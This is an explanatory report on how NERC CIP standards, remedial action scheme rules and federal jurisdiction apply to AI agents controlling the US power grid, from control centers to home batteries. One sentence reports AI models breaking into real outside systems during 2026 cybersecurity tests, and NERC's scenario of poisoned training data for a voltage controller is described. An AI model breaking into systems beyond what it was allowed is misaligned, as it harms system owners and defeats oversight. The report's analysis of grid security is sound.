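A designer can make the reactor shut down when the link to its remote operators fails. This is simple and safe for the core, but it lets anyone who can jam the signal turn off the power. The designer can instead let the reactor keep running under its own automation, which makes it fully autonomous until the link is restored, even if its license describes it as remotely operated. A data center with grid power could accept the automatic shutdown. A town that depends on one reactor for heat in winter might be safer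 with a reactor that keeps running, provided its on-site software has fixed limits and someone nearby can shut it down by hand.

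## The NERC CIP standards for grid control systems

Most power plants that adjust their output to outside signals get those signals from a grid control center. NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards limit who and what can access the computers in these centers. The standards resemble the NRC's cyber security rule for reactors, but a company's duties under CIP depend on how much of the grid a computer could affect.

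### The 2003 blackout

In January 2003, the Slammer worm reached FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse nuclear plant. At 2:14 p.m. on August 14, the alarm software in the company's Ohio control room stalled, and the operators did not notice. The server running the software failed 27 minutes later. A backup server took over all of its programs, including the stalled alarm software, and failed after another 13 minutes.

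Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Without alarms, the operators did not realize that their part of the grid was in trouble, and they did not act on telephone warnings. At about 4:06 p.m. a fourth major line overloaded, and within minutes the failure spread across the northeastern United States and Ontario. About 50 million people lost power. The software's maker later traced the stall to a defect that appeared only after a rare coincidence of timing.

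The US-Canadian task force that investigated the 2003 blackout, which did not involve an attack, found that FirstEnergy had violated NERC's reliability standards. NERC could not fine the company because compliance was voluntary, as it had been since 1965 according to a timeline in ReliabilityFirst's *CIP Low Impact from the Ground Up 2025 Workshop Presentations* (2025). ReliabilityFirst is one of six regional bodies that enforce the standards with NERC. The task force recommended mandatory standards with penalties, and Congress provided for them in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which added section 215 to the Federal Power Act.

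FERC approved the first eight CIP standards in January 2008. They deal with intrusion and misuse rather than ordinary software defects. A separate operating standard now addresses the 2003 alarm failure by requiring control centers to have a monitor that warns operators when the alarm software stops working.

### The 15-minute test

In 2013 FERC approved version 5 of the CIP standards, whose structure is still in use. A device falls under the standards if its loss, degradation or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the bulk electric system (BES) needs to run reliably (Federal Register, 2013). Most of the duties apply to BES cyber systems, each made up of one or more such devices.

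The 15 minutes start when the device acts wrongly or fails to act when needed, so malicious code that has been dormant for a year still counts. A company also cannot exclude a device just because it has a spare, which makes sense because an intruder who can reach one copy can often reach the other.

Software that changes the output of power plants every few seconds clearly passes the test. A model that forecasts tomorrow's demand normally does not, because operators have hours to notice a bad forecast before it affects the grid. The test depends on how quickly an error would affect the grid, regardless of the model's accuracy or complexity.

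Companies then rate each BES cyber system under standard CIP-002. The main thresholds are these:

| Rating | Typical systems |
|---|---|
| High impact | Those in the control centers of reliability coordinators, which oversee whole regions, and of balancing authorities that control at least 3,000 megawatts in one interconnection |
| Medium impact | Those that could affect at least 1,500 megawatts of generation at one site; those at 500-kilovolt substations; those in smaller control centers that control at least 1,500 megawatts |
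| Low impact | All other BES cyber systems |

NERC's drafters took the 1,500-megawatt figure from the largest reserves that balancing authorities kept for a sudden loss of generation, so the grid should be able to absorb a smaller loss.

Owners can design a plant to stay below the threshold. For example, if one control system runs all four 500-megawatt units at a plant, it affects 2,000 megawatts and has a medium rating. If each unit has its own separate system, each system affects only 500 megawatts and has a low rating.

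An AI that adjusted all four units together to save fuel would bring back the medium rating. The owner could avoid this by installing a separate copy of the model on each unit. All four copies would have the same flaws and could fail in the same way at the same time, but each would still have a low rating because CIP-002 rates each system by itself. The NRC's policy on common-cause failure addresses this risk, but the CIP ratings have no equivalent.

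### Duties at high and medium impact

Under CIP-004, everyone with access to a high-impact system needs training and a background check that covers seven years of criminal history. A company must remove a dismissed employee's access within 24 hours. CIP-005 requires an electronic perimeter around the systems. Only traffic with a documented reason may cross it, and people who connect from outside must go through an intermediate computer and use multi-factor authentication.

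CIP-007, which NERC filed in its *Proposed Reliability Standards* (2015), requires a company to check for new security patches at least every 35 days. Within another 35 days, the company must install them or adopt a plan to reduce the risk. CIP-010 requires it to record a baseline of each system's operating system, other software, open network ports and patches. Staff must authorize and document every change from the baseline. For high-impact systems, they must also test each change beforehand and look for unauthorized changes every 35 days.

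CIP-013 covers the supply chain. Before buying equipment or software, a company must follow a plan for assessing the vendor's security, including how the vendor will report incidents and weaknesses. In September 2025 FERC ordered NERC to address further supply chain risks and to extend the standards to more network-connected equipment, and gave it 18 months to respond.

Perimeter defenses do little about an intruder who is already inside, so CIP-015 requires companies to monitor their internal network traffic. It covers high-impact systems and medium-impact systems with outside network connections, according to Certrec's *Most Significant NERC CIP Updates for 2026*. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP September 2026 Update Letter* (2026) lists an effective date of October 1, 2028, with a revised version following a year later.

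### One AI agent in two places

Suppose a balancing authority with 20,000 megawatts of generation installs an AI agent that reads the area control error and sends dispatch commands to power plants. The agent could disturb the grid within seconds, so the server that runs it is part of a high-impact BES cyber system.

Suppose the same agent controls the output of a single 200-megawatt solar farm. The farm belongs to the bulk electric system, which generally includes plants above 75 megavolt-amperes, and its controls meet the 15-minute test. But because the farm is far below 1,500 megawatts, its systems are low impact, and almost all the requirements that apply to them come from one standard, CIP-003.

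| Duty | Large control center | 200-megawatt solar farm |
|---|---|---|
| People | Training, background checks and individual authorization | A reminder about security practices at least every 15 months |
| Network access | Perimeter that blocks all traffic without a documented reason; multi-factor authentication for people who connect remotely | Only necessary traffic may enter or leave; authentication of remote users from July 2029 |
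| Vendor connections | Company must be able to see and cut off vendor sessions | The same, plus detection of malicious traffic in vendor connections |
| Patching | Check every 35 days | None |
| Change control | Baseline, authorization, and testing before each change | None |
| Supply chain | Security assessment before purchase | None |
| Monitoring | Inside the network, from October 2028 | Traffic into and out of the site, from July 2029 |
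| Incidents | Response plan, tested at least every 15 months | Response plan, tested at least every three years |

The CIP standards do not require a person to approve the agent's commands at either place. A separate standard still requires certified operators on duty at the control center. At the solar farm, the owner could let the agent run the inverters around the clock and install a new version every night without recording a baseline.

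The owner's duties grow if it adds more farms. A company that controls seven such farms from one room controls 1,400 megawatts. An eighth raises the total to 1,600 and makes the control center medium impact. The company must then meet most of the requirements in the table's middle column, even if the agent's code has not changed.

The remote-access rule is also a poor fit for AI agents. Its current multi-factor authentication requirement covers access by a person and excludes communication between systems, so the company could argue that it does not cover an agent connecting from another network. The perimeter rule would still apply, as would the vendor-connection rule if a vendor ran the agent.

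### Why large utilities cannot run the agent in the cloud

No CIP standard prohibits cloud services. FERC describes the standards as results-based and says that companies may choose their own technology. But the standards apply to particular devices, while a cloud customer's service runs on whatever servers the provider has available. NERC concedes in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services* that the standards' reliance on physical assets prevents companies from using the cloud compliantly for BES cyber systems.

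If the balancing authority put its agent in a public cloud, it would have trouble meeting several CIP requirements. It could not identify the devices running the agent, because the provider moves work among servers, and it could not draw a perimeter around machines that other customers also use. It would have to authorize and check the provider's employees who had access to those machines, control entry to the building that houses them, and keep a baseline and patch records for computers it never sees.

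A provider could supply some of this evidence, but the volume is large. Even for a system that only controls or monitors access to the grid computers, about 95 requirements and parts of requirements apply, according to Energy Central. So although none of the standards was written as a ban, they are a firm obstacle in practice. In January 2026 the consultant Tom Alrich wrote in *Waist deep in the Big Muddy* that larger utilities and power producers could not run grid control in the cloud without risking violations of many requirements.

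Small operators have more freedom because low-impact duties do not require a list of devices. Lew Folkerth, a consultant at ReliabilityFirst who serves on NERC's cloud drafting team, reported that some already run control centers for power plants in the cloud. Some of these operators are growing past 1,500 megawatts (Folkerth, 2026, *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services*). Their cloud software would then have to meet standards that do not fit it.

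Software that only stores or analyzes sensitive information about grid systems comes under different rules. Since January 2024, revised standards have let companies protect this information with methods such as encryption, which makes cloud storage workable. A utility may therefore use a cloud-based model to study its network plans, as long as it protects the information and the model has no effect on the grid within 15 minutes.

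A utility that wants to use an AI agent for real-time control can buy a model that runs on the utility's own servers inside the perimeter. This satisfies the device-based rules, but the utility gives up automatic updates and any model available only over the internet.

### Frequent updates and learning models

Updates are a burden for staff even when the model runs on the utility's own servers. If the developer releases a new version each week, staff have to authorize, test and document 52 changes a year for this one program. They must also verify where each version came from and that nobody altered it. A large utility could automate much of this work, so change control would slow the deployment of a frequently updated model but not prevent it.

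A model that keeps learning in service is harder to fit into the CIP standards. The baseline lists software versions, and it is unclear whether a model's learned parameters count as software or data. If they are software, the utility cannot check each change beforehand, the same problem a reactor owner has under the NRC's cyber security rule. If they are data, like the settings that operators change every day, the model's behavior could change greatly without triggering change control. A cautious utility would freeze the model and treat each retrained version as new software.

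Change control requires staff to test whether a change weakens security controls such as logging and passwords, but not whether the new version dispatches power plants better or worse than the old one.

None of the CIP duties covers whether a model's decisions are sound. An agent with perfect records and a secure perimeter could still respond to an unusual drop in frequency by lowering generation. NERC's operating standards cover the results of such decisions. For example, a balancing authority may not let its area control error stay outside a set limit for more than 30 consecutive minutes. That gives the authority a strong reason to test the agent, but it does not have to prove anything to NERC before switching the agent on, whereas a reactor owner would have to satisfy its own regulator before using a protection system.

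### What the CIP roadmap found

NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (January 2026), a review of whether its standards still match the risks, concludes that most of the technology that runs generation, transmission and balancing is now outside the rules for medium- and high-impact systems. The share that those stronger rules cover has shrunk over the past decade and is still shrinking, as more of the grid depends on low-impact sites and on resources below the CIP thresholds.

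Remote access makes this more serious. NERC found that perhaps nearly all new generation can be reached remotely, often by outside firms that are not registered with NERC. If a maintenance firm can send commands to ten 200-megawatt solar farms with different owners, someone who broke into the firm could disconnect 2,000 megawatts. That exceeds the threshold for rating a single plant medium-impact, even though each farm is rated low-impact.

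The review began with 34 risks, which NERC asked the industry to rank in July 2025. Staff then assessed 22 of them for likelihood, impact and existing protection. NERC cautions that the scores are based partly on judgment and support only rough categories of high, medium and low risk. The finding about coverage is based on what equipment is on the grid and how companies rate it, so it does not depend on the scores.

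One of the 34 risks was an attack on AI tools. In NERC's scenario, someone corrupts the training data of an autonomous voltage system, which then moves transformer settings back and forth until some customers lose power. The roadmap makes no recommendations specific to AI. Its proposals on access, software management and vendors would make such an attack harder, but they would not reveal that training data had been corrupted before it reached the utility.

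NERC recommended multi-factor authentication for people who connect remotely to low-impact systems, and it wanted protection for signals on telephone companies' networks. The current standard on control center communications, CIP-012, covers links between control centers but not links from a control center to a power plant. Automatic generation control signals often travel from control centers to plants over older protocols, which often have no encryption. An intruder on the carrier's network could therefore falsify an AI agent's commands after they left a well-protected control center. Access rules matter even at utilities that use no AI, because AI models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, as Anthropic reported of its own models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

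### Stronger rules for low-impact sites

FERC and NERC began strengthening the low-impact rules before the roadmap. CIP-003-9, which took effect on April 1, 2026, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP March 2026 Update Letter* (2026), added the duties on vendor connections. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* (2023) explained that such controls had previously applied only to more critical systems.

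A further revision, CIP-003-11, takes effect on July 1, 2029. Companies will have to authenticate remote users, protect passwords and similar information in transit, and detect malicious traffic into or out of low-impact sites that have outside connections. FERC approved the revision in March 2026 because a coordinated attack on many small sites could do far more damage than an attack on one.

Two individual commenters, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, considered the proposal too weak. Haddad objected that companies would have to detect intruders without having to act on what they found, and cited the Volt Typhoon hackers, who had remained inside victims' networks. Ravnitzky wanted deadlines for responding and barriers to stop an intruder from moving between systems. FERC responded in *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) that companies must already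 have incident response plans for low-impact systems, and that NERC would develop better guidance on response.

FERC's answer addresses part of the objection. A plan makes a response more likely, but without a deadline a small owner could take weeks to respond. That would be a long time if the intruder were software that could try many sites at once. The 2029 date adds to the problem, since the standard's requirements had been recommended three and a half years before FERC approved them.

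### Revisions for virtual machines and the cloud

Virtualization lets one physical computer run several virtual machines, which are software that behaves like separate computers. This does not fit well with rules that assume each program has its own physical computer. In March 2026, FERC approved 11 revised standards that accommodate virtualization. Companies do not have to use virtualization, but the standards become mandatory on July 1, 2028, and companies may adopt them earlier on set dates.

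The most useful revision for AI is the one to the change control rules. Companies will be able to manage changes without relying on a fixed baseline, which suits software that moves among machines or that its owner replaces often. The revised standards do not solve the problem of public clouds, where another company owns the machines.

NERC has a separate project for the cloud. Its drafting team first tried to amend the existing standards and add a new one, but dropped that approach in August 2025 because the changes had become too extensive. It then proposed a parallel set numbered from 100, so that CIP-102 would correspond to CIP-002. The new standards would set objectives, and each company would write a security plan showing how it meets them. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) calls the project a potentially fundamental shift away from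 compliance based on hardware.

A company would have to use the 100 series for any system with a cloud component. For other systems it could choose either set. The balancing authority in the example could then lawfully host its dispatch agent in the cloud if its plan met the objectives and the auditors accepted its evidence.

Companies that commented on a white paper in early 2026 reacted well to the idea, though many worried about keeping two sets of standards indefinitely. The team published drafts of four standards and took informal comments on them from July 8 to August 21, according to HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026). The drafts keep the 15-minute test but apply it to "cyber services or systems" instead of devices.

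The consultant Alrich objects that the drafts define neither "cyber service" nor "cyber system", although the virtualization revisions that FERC approved in March 2026 include a definition of "cyber system". After the 2013 revision, companies and auditors argued for years about the undefined word "programmable" before settling on an unwritten understanding. In *Back to the "Definitions Wars"?*, Alrich predicts similar arguments over whether each of the hundreds of components in a cloud program is its own system. The same question would arise for an AI agent that calls several models and outside tools.

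The team had planned its first vote for September 2026 but now expects to start voting no earlier than 2027. Alrich thinks the standards are unlikely to be in force before 2030. Until then, a large utility that moves real-time control to the cloud does so at its own risk.

### What compliance costs and what violations cost

Utilities complain more about having to prove their security than about the security measures themselves. A company that must check 200 software sources for patches every 35 days makes about 2,100 checks a year and has to keep a record of each one for auditors. Staff could otherwise spend that time looking for intruders.

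The companies also argue that the rules can make them less secure. Vendors are moving their products to the cloud, and Folkerth reported that security software installed on site is becoming less capable and more expensive than the cloud versions. NERC included regulatory lag among its 34 risks, with a scenario in which a utility cancels a cloud security tool while waiting for guidance and an intruder stays undetected for more than 200 days.

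Trade associations for utilities and power producers supported CIP-003-11 but opposed a proposal that FERC order NERC to do another study of threats to low-impact systems. They said the study would be inefficient because the industry was already working on several related projects. NERC agreed and said the study would duplicate existing work.

FERC has responded to complaints about cost by allowing flexibility but requiring reporting. Under the current standards, a company whose old equipment cannot meet certain requirements applies for an exception. NERC wanted to let companies decide for themselves whether they needed one wherever a requirement applied "per system capability", partly to reduce paperwork. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) accepted that wording but directed NERC to set criteria, make companies report each use, and send FERC annual totals. It did not require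 NERC to approve each exception.

That compromise seems reasonable, and it would matter for AI. NERC's example of a system that might need an exception is a "black box" device with few settings. A vendor could sell a control agent in such a device, which would be unable to produce the logs or accept the configuration a requirement calls for. Without reporting, FERC would not know how many utilities had decided for themselves that a requirement did not apply to their AI.

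NERC also says it does not want to add new duties indiscriminately, and the three impact ratings already spare most sites the most expensive ones. The industry's case is strongest on cloud security tools, where the rules can block a better product. Its case against multi-factor authentication at low-impact sites is weaker. Some old equipment cannot support multi-factor authentication, but the roadmap recommends it only for remote access, and stolen passwords are one of the easiest ways for attackers to get in.

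In January 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty, then the largest for CIP violations, against a group of companies it did not name. The settlement covered 127 violations, 13 of which NERC judged to be serious risks. NERC blamed the violations partly on managers who were not engaged enough and business units that did not work together. The penalty averaged about $79,000 per violation, while the law allows more than $1.5 million per violation per day.

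Companies report many violations themselves, and regional bodies audit their compliance, at least every three years for a balancing authority. If a balancing authority updated its AI agent weekly, about 156 versions would run between audits. The auditors would examine the records of those changes but would not have to judge how well any version had controlled the grid.

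## AI assistants in grid control rooms

The CIP standards control who can access the computers in a grid control center. Other NERC standards require certified people to run the grid, but let certain automatic schemes act alone after an outside review. Most AI in control rooms only advises the operators, so it does not need that review.

A control room operator watches power flows and voltages across a region and steps in when a line or transformer nears its limit. The operator might tell a power plant to change its output, or order a switching action, which opens or closes circuit breakers to disconnect or connect a line. Switching shifts power to other lines, which can relieve an overload or cause a new one elsewhere.

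### Certified operators and their authority

Standard PER-003 requires reliability coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission operators (the companies that run the high-voltage network in an area) to fill their real-time operating positions with people who hold a NERC certificate. An AI cannot hold one, so a company that replaced its whole shift with software would violate PER-003 however well the software worked. The standard does not cover which equipment sends commands, and automatic generation control has adjusted the output of power plants for decades while certified operators watched.

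NERC's standard TOP-001, *Transmission Operations*, requires a transmission operator to keep its area reliable "via its own actions or by issuing Operating Instructions". NERC's glossary defines an Operating Instruction as a command by operating personnel, and a discussion of options does not count as one. Power plants and local utilities must obey these commands unless doing so would be physically impossible, unsafe or illegal. If an AI agent called a power plant and told it to cut output, the plant would have no duty under TOP-001 to comply.

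A company's "own actions" are a broader category, because a company acts through its equipment as well as its staff. TOP-001 does not require a person to approve each command. The two standards therefore keep people in the control room and responsible for the grid, but do not rule out closed-loop control.

### Schemes that may act alone

Grid companies already let some equipment make large changes without an operator's approval. NERC's *RAS Definition Development* (2014) proposed defining a remedial action scheme as one that detects "predetermined System conditions" and automatically takes corrective action. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt plant sends its power over two lines that can carry 600 megawatts each. If one line disconnects, the other is overloaded by 400 megawatts. A remedial action scheme monitors both lines and cuts the plant's output to 600 megawatts as soon as either one disconnects.

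Remedial action schemes can do damage by acting at the wrong time. Henneberg and Erwin recount in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes* that FERC found some of NERC's early rules for these schemes to be "fill in the blank" standards and refused to enforce them. FERC's *Order No. 837* (2017) approved the replacement, PRC-012-2.

That standard, NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), requires the scheme's owner to give the reliability coordinator its design, logic and settings before putting it into service. The coordinator has four months to review them, and the owner must resolve every reliability problem the coordinator finds before getting approval. NERC assigned the review to reliability coordinators because they have the widest view of the grid and are unlikely to have a stake in the scheme.

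The main test assumes that a component fails, however unlikely the failure. If any single component malfunctions and triggers the scheme unnecessarily, the grid must stay stable, with line flows and voltages within limits. If a component fails when the grid needs the scheme, the grid must still perform as well as planners require for that event. In the example, engineers would check that an unnecessary 400-megawatt cut does no serious harm, and the owner might add a second controller in case the first fails. Schemes that could not cause a cascading failure or serious instability are exempt from this test.

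After approval, the scheme's owner must analyze every operation or failure to operate within 120 days. A planning coordinator re-evaluates the scheme at least every five years, and the owner tests it every six years, or every 12 if its potential impact is limited.

### What AI does in control rooms today

*Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain et al., 2024) reports that the United States has about 140 primary and backup transmission control centers, which process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds. A working group of CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, listed data overload and the growing mental load on operators among the problems AI might ease.

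The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, is testing an assistant called Genie for managing outages. Owners of lines and plants send in reports when they take equipment out of service, and operators have to work out how the outages affect the grid, often under time pressure. Genie picks out the important terms in the reports, matches them with system and weather data, and gives operators a plain-language summary. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, describes the pilot but gives no figures for time saved or errors made.

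The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, also keeps its AI in an advisory role. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes decision support that gives operators real-time recommendations, along with better forecasts. PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, has experimented with several uses of AI. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concludes that the technology has enormous potential that PJM will not realize "overnight".

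The national laboratories are developing tools for the same operators. At the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies, Choi and colleagues are building eGridGPT, which combines language models with a simulated copy of the grid. They want it to help operators connect alarms with possible responses and to estimate grid conditions where measurements are missing. They also call for rigorous testing and human oversight. The laboratory's slides, *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), borrow principles from other high-risk industries, including deference to people with specialized knowledge. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's ChatGrid uses generative AI to help people visualize the grid. That laboratory's survey, *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications*, reviews existing research and what still needs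 work.

According to Choi and colleagues, one advantage of pretrained models is that a utility can adapt them with little AI expertise of its own. This makes the tools cheaper to adopt, but it also means fewer people at the utility could work out why a model gave bad advice.

Entergy Louisiana runs one of the few systems that act on equipment. It is on the local distribution network, where NERC's standards largely do not apply. The system uses smart meter data to predict which transformers are close to failure, and it can also reroute power automatically. Stewart and colleagues repeat a report that it has prevented 536 outages and avoided more than 48,000 outage minutes. The average of about 90 minutes per outage is plausible, but both totals are estimates of what would have happened without the system, and Stewart and colleagues do not explain how the estimates were made.

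### Ranking uses by the harm a failure would do

NERC published non-binding advice on AI in real-time operations in a November 2024 white paper. Stewart and colleagues recommend the paper to utilities as a guide to common pitfalls, and cite a NERC report for the warning that people often assume an AI reasons as they do. NERC's later CIP roadmap added no recommendations specific to AI.

Stewart and colleagues offer a more detailed way to sort uses. They considered how each of ten known kinds of attack on machine learning, such as feeding a model false data or tampering with its training, would affect a given use. They rated the consequences by nine criteria, including outage size, safety and cost. For some uses, they also rated the consequences of doing without AI.

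| Use | Example of a failure | Consequence if the AI fails | Consequence of not using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting equipment failures | False sensor data cause staff to miss needed maintenance | Lowest | Low |
| Checking grid models against a central data store | Mislabeled data lead engineers to accept a wrong model | Moderate | Not rated |
| Locating faults | Technicians' mistaken corrections teach the model to ignore some anomalies | Moderate to high | High |
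| Autonomous grid control | False frequency data make the system split the grid unnecessarily | Highest | Moderate |

By these ratings, a utility should be more willing to use AI to find faults than to control the grid. Autonomous control is the only use in the table for which an AI failure is clearly rated worse than having no AI. The ratings are judgments of how bad a failure would be and don't include how likely it is. Stewart and colleagues also caution that a use they rate as moderate could be high-risk at another utility.

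Under this approach, an AI that writes outage messages to customers can run without supervision, but a person should supervise one that controls a transmission breaker.

### From recommending to executing

An operator who reads an AI's recommendation and opens the breaker is making the decision, so the NERC standards PER-003 and TOP-001 apply as they would without the AI. If the AI opens the breaker itself, which rules apply depends mostly on whether it counts as a remedial action scheme.

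NERC's definition of a remedial action scheme excludes several kinds of automatic control. One is a sequence of steps that a system operator starts by hand. An AI could plan ten switching steps and carry them all out after one click by the operator, and PRC-012 would not require anyone outside the company to review it. Another is a scheme that remotely switches capacitors and reactors, devices that raise or lower voltage, when an operator would otherwise have switched them to regulate voltage. An AI could lawfully do this switching around the clock, as long as certified operators stayed on duty. The computer running it would probably meet the 15-minute test in the CIP standards, so the company would have to protect it under those standards.

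An AI that disconnects lines or power plants to prevent an overload is much closer to a remedial action scheme. PRC-012 doesn't mention AI, and a narrow design could probably win approval. Suppose a frozen model acts only under a predetermined condition, the loss of one of three named lines, and chooses only which of five 400-megawatt generators to disconnect. The reliability coordinator decides which parts of a scheme count as components, so it could count the model as one and require the grid to survive the model's worst mistake, disconnecting all five generators and losing 2,000 megawatts. A conventional device that allowed only one disconnection at a time would reduce the loss to 400 megawatts, and the owner could then argue for approval without knowing how often the model errs.

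Keeping approval would be harder than getting it, because any change to a scheme's logic beyond correcting errors needs a new review. An owner may adjust a single threshold without one, for instance from 500 to 450 megawatts. Retraining a model changes its logic throughout, so each new version would probably need approval. If every review took the full four months, the owner could replace the model at most three times a year.

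PRC-012 also has weaknesses as a check on AI. A test every six years can show that the equipment works, but it covers very little of what a model might do. The single-component test doesn't cover a fault shared by redundant copies, so two computers running the same model could pass it and still make the same mistake.

An AI that decides which conditions call for action does not fit the definition well, because nobody predetermined the conditions. Read literally, the definition might exempt the most open-ended agent from a review that the simple two-line scheme must pass. A reliability coordinator would probably reject that reading, but the text is open to dispute. NERC could settle the matter by extending the definition to any software that reconfigures the transmission network without an operator's approval. TOP-001 would not have to change, and PER-003 would only if a company wanted an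 unstaffed control room. The review would still be less independent where the organization using the AI is its own reliability coordinator, as ERCOT is.

Stewart and colleagues propose that utilities introduce automation in stages. The AI first runs in "shadow mode", in which staff compare its suggestions with what operators did. Then it recommends actions for operators to approve. Once it has met set criteria, such as 99% of its recommendations proving correct, it can carry out specific functions by itself. For switching, 99% would be far too low. At 20 switching actions a day, the system would get one wrong every five days on average, and in the last stage no operator would be there to catch it.

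A conventional program could catch many of those errors. Power-flow software uses physical laws to calculate how power would redistribute after a switching action, so a utility could let the AI propose an action and block it if the software predicts an overload. Designers of nuclear protection systems cannot easily get a check this good. It would still fail if both programs relied on the same wrong measurement, such as a signal that a breaker is closed when it is open. Stewart and colleagues suggest that utilities could relax such checks as they come to trust the AI. That seems unwise, since the check is easy to run and matters most in conditions that are new to the AI.

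### Can operators keep up?

The case for automation is that operators can run out of time. Suppose a storm overloads eight lines at once, and each can carry the extra power for 15 minutes before it has to disconnect. An operator who needs three minutes to check each recommendation can deal with only five of the eight lines in time. Stewart and colleagues argue more generally that the grid is becoming too complex for people to manage alone, and that refusing AI also has risks, including slower responses and longer outages.

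The 2003 blackout supports only part of this argument. FirstEnergy's operators had about an hour to act before the final collapse, but their alarms had stopped working. An assistant that detected the lost lines could have helped them without any authority to act. The collapse itself took only minutes, too fast for people to manage by telephone. An AI in a control center would also be too slow for the fastest events, because measurements typically arrive every few seconds and relays disconnect a faulted line much sooner than that. Closed-loop AI would therefore be most useful for problems that develop over tens of seconds to several minutes, when there are too many for the staff on duty to handle.

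Operators could also authorize the AI before a storm to take a particular step if a particular line failed. Because this arrangement would detect predetermined conditions and act automatically, it would probably count as a remedial action scheme, and the four-month review would take too long for a storm expected the next day. A faster review for temporary, tightly limited schemes would help more than a general permission for AI to switch lines.

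The case for keeping a human operator rests partly on the need for information that sensors don't supply. In Utah in 2024, a woman climbed onto an energized transformer, and the utility cut the power to protect her, leaving more than 800 homes without electricity. California utilities make a similar choice on a larger scale when they shut off lines in dry, windy weather to prevent wildfires. Stewart and colleagues would build such priorities into the AI's objectives. That can work for a wildfire rule that a utility has written in advance, but a person still has to recognize the cases nobody planned for.

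Operators who only approve recommendations may not be much protection. They tend to stop checking advice that is usually right, and Stewart and colleagues warn that operators may lose the skills they would need if the AI failed. A control room that relies on its operators as a backup would have to keep them practicing without the AI, perhaps on a simulator or for a few shifts each month.

Several AIs acting at once can also create risks. Stewart and colleagues list synchronized responses that destabilize frequency or voltage, and cite a RAND study that found operators' decisions can conflict if only some of them have AI help. Suppose two neighboring companies each let an agent relieve its own overloads. One agent shifts power onto the neighbor's lines, the neighbor's agent pushes it back, and the breakers keep switching while both overloads remain. The reliability coordinator must check a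 remedial action scheme beforehand for harmful interactions with other schemes, and it keeps a database of the schemes in its area. An agent that doesn't meet the definition of a remedial action scheme would get no such check under PRC-012, and the neighboring company might not know that it existed.

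## Home solar, batteries and aggregators outside the federal rules

NERC's standards apply to companies that own or run parts of the bulk power system, but a growing share of the equipment that affects the grid is in homes and small businesses. These distributed energy resources are small generators, batteries and controllable loads connected to local distribution lines, and software controls many of them without a person approving each action. A company that controls enough of them over the internet can move as much power as a large plant without having to register with NERC.

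### Inverters, firmware and aggregators

Solar panels and batteries supply direct current, which an inverter converts to the alternating current used by the grid. The inverter's software sets how much power to send out and disconnects the equipment if the grid's voltage or frequency leaves a permitted range. The inverter can also supply or absorb reactive power, which does no useful work but raises or lowers the voltage on nearby lines. A home system typically produces 5 to 15 kilowatts, according to *SUN:DOWN* (2025), a study of solar equipment by the security company Forescout.

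Many home inverters connect to the internet through a communication module. The module sends readings to the maker's cloud service, where the owner can see them in a phone app, and receives commands and new firmware, the software built into the device. This lets the maker repair a defect in a million homes without sending a technician. The maker, or anyone who breaks into its systems, can also change how all those inverters behave. The one-way links at nuclear plants are meant to prevent this kind of inward traffic.

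An aggregator is a company that controls many distributed energy resources remotely as one block. It signs up homeowners, connects its software to their devices, often through the makers' cloud services, and sells the combined output. Suppose an aggregator has 20,000 home batteries of 5 kilowatts each, and the grid operator wants 60 megawatts on a hot evening. The aggregator's software checks how much charge each battery holds, leaves out those whose owners want to keep power for an outage, and sends 15,000 others a command to discharge at 4 kilowatts. Nobody could review 15,000 commands one by one, so aggregators normally use closed-loop control, and their staff choose the strategy and watch the totals.

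### Where federal authority stops

Home batteries connect to local distribution lines, so states set most of the rules for them. The CIP standards apply only to companies that NERC has registered, and until recently the owners of most solar and wind plants below 75 megavolt-amperes did not have to register.

Several grid disturbances showed the risk in that threshold. In the 2021 Odessa disturbance in Texas, for example, many solar plants unexpectedly cut their output after a fault. In 2024 FERC approved a new registration class, Category 2, and owners had until May 2026 to register.

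| Equipment | Must its owner or operator register with NERC? | Do the CIP standards apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Solar or wind plant above 75 megavolt-amperes, connected at 100 kilovolts or more | Yes | Yes, usually at low impact |
| Other inverter-based plants of at least 20 megavolt-amperes, connected at 60 kilovolts or more | Yes, as Category 2 | No |
| Smaller plants, and rooftop systems of any kind | No | No |
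| Aggregator of home batteries | No category fits it | No |

Category 2 owners must meet reliability standards written for inverters. One of these, PRC-030, requires them to identify, analyze and correct unexpected changes in a plant's output. That would help uncover an AI controller that behaved strangely, but only afterwards. The plants still fall outside the definition of the bulk electric system, so registration does not subject their owners to the CIP duties on passwords, vendor connections or network traffic.

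FERC has also tried to make home systems more visible to grid planners. Its Order 901 of 2023 covers reliability risks from inverters of every size, including those behind a customer's meter, according to NERC's *Standards Committee (SC) Meeting* (2025). A Federal Register notice of February 2026 describes NERC's request to approve a definition of "distributed energy resource" and standards for sharing data. These measures help planners predict what home inverters will do in a disturbance, but they do not regulate who may send commands to an inverter.

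FERC is more directly connected to aggregators because it regulates wholesale markets. Order 2222, issued in 2020, requires regional market operators to let aggregations as small as 100 kilowatts compete with power plants. Customers of small utilities can take part only if their local regulator agrees. The order does not bind the main Texas market, which is outside FERC's jurisdiction. Market operators are putting the order into effect on different dates, some near the end of the decade.

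An aggregator in these markets must meet metering and data requirements. The local utility can review which devices join and can override a dispatch that would endanger its lines. But FERC's Order 2222, which opened the markets to aggregators, has no equivalent of the CIP standards, so FERC lacks the control over aggregators' computers that it has over a large plant's.

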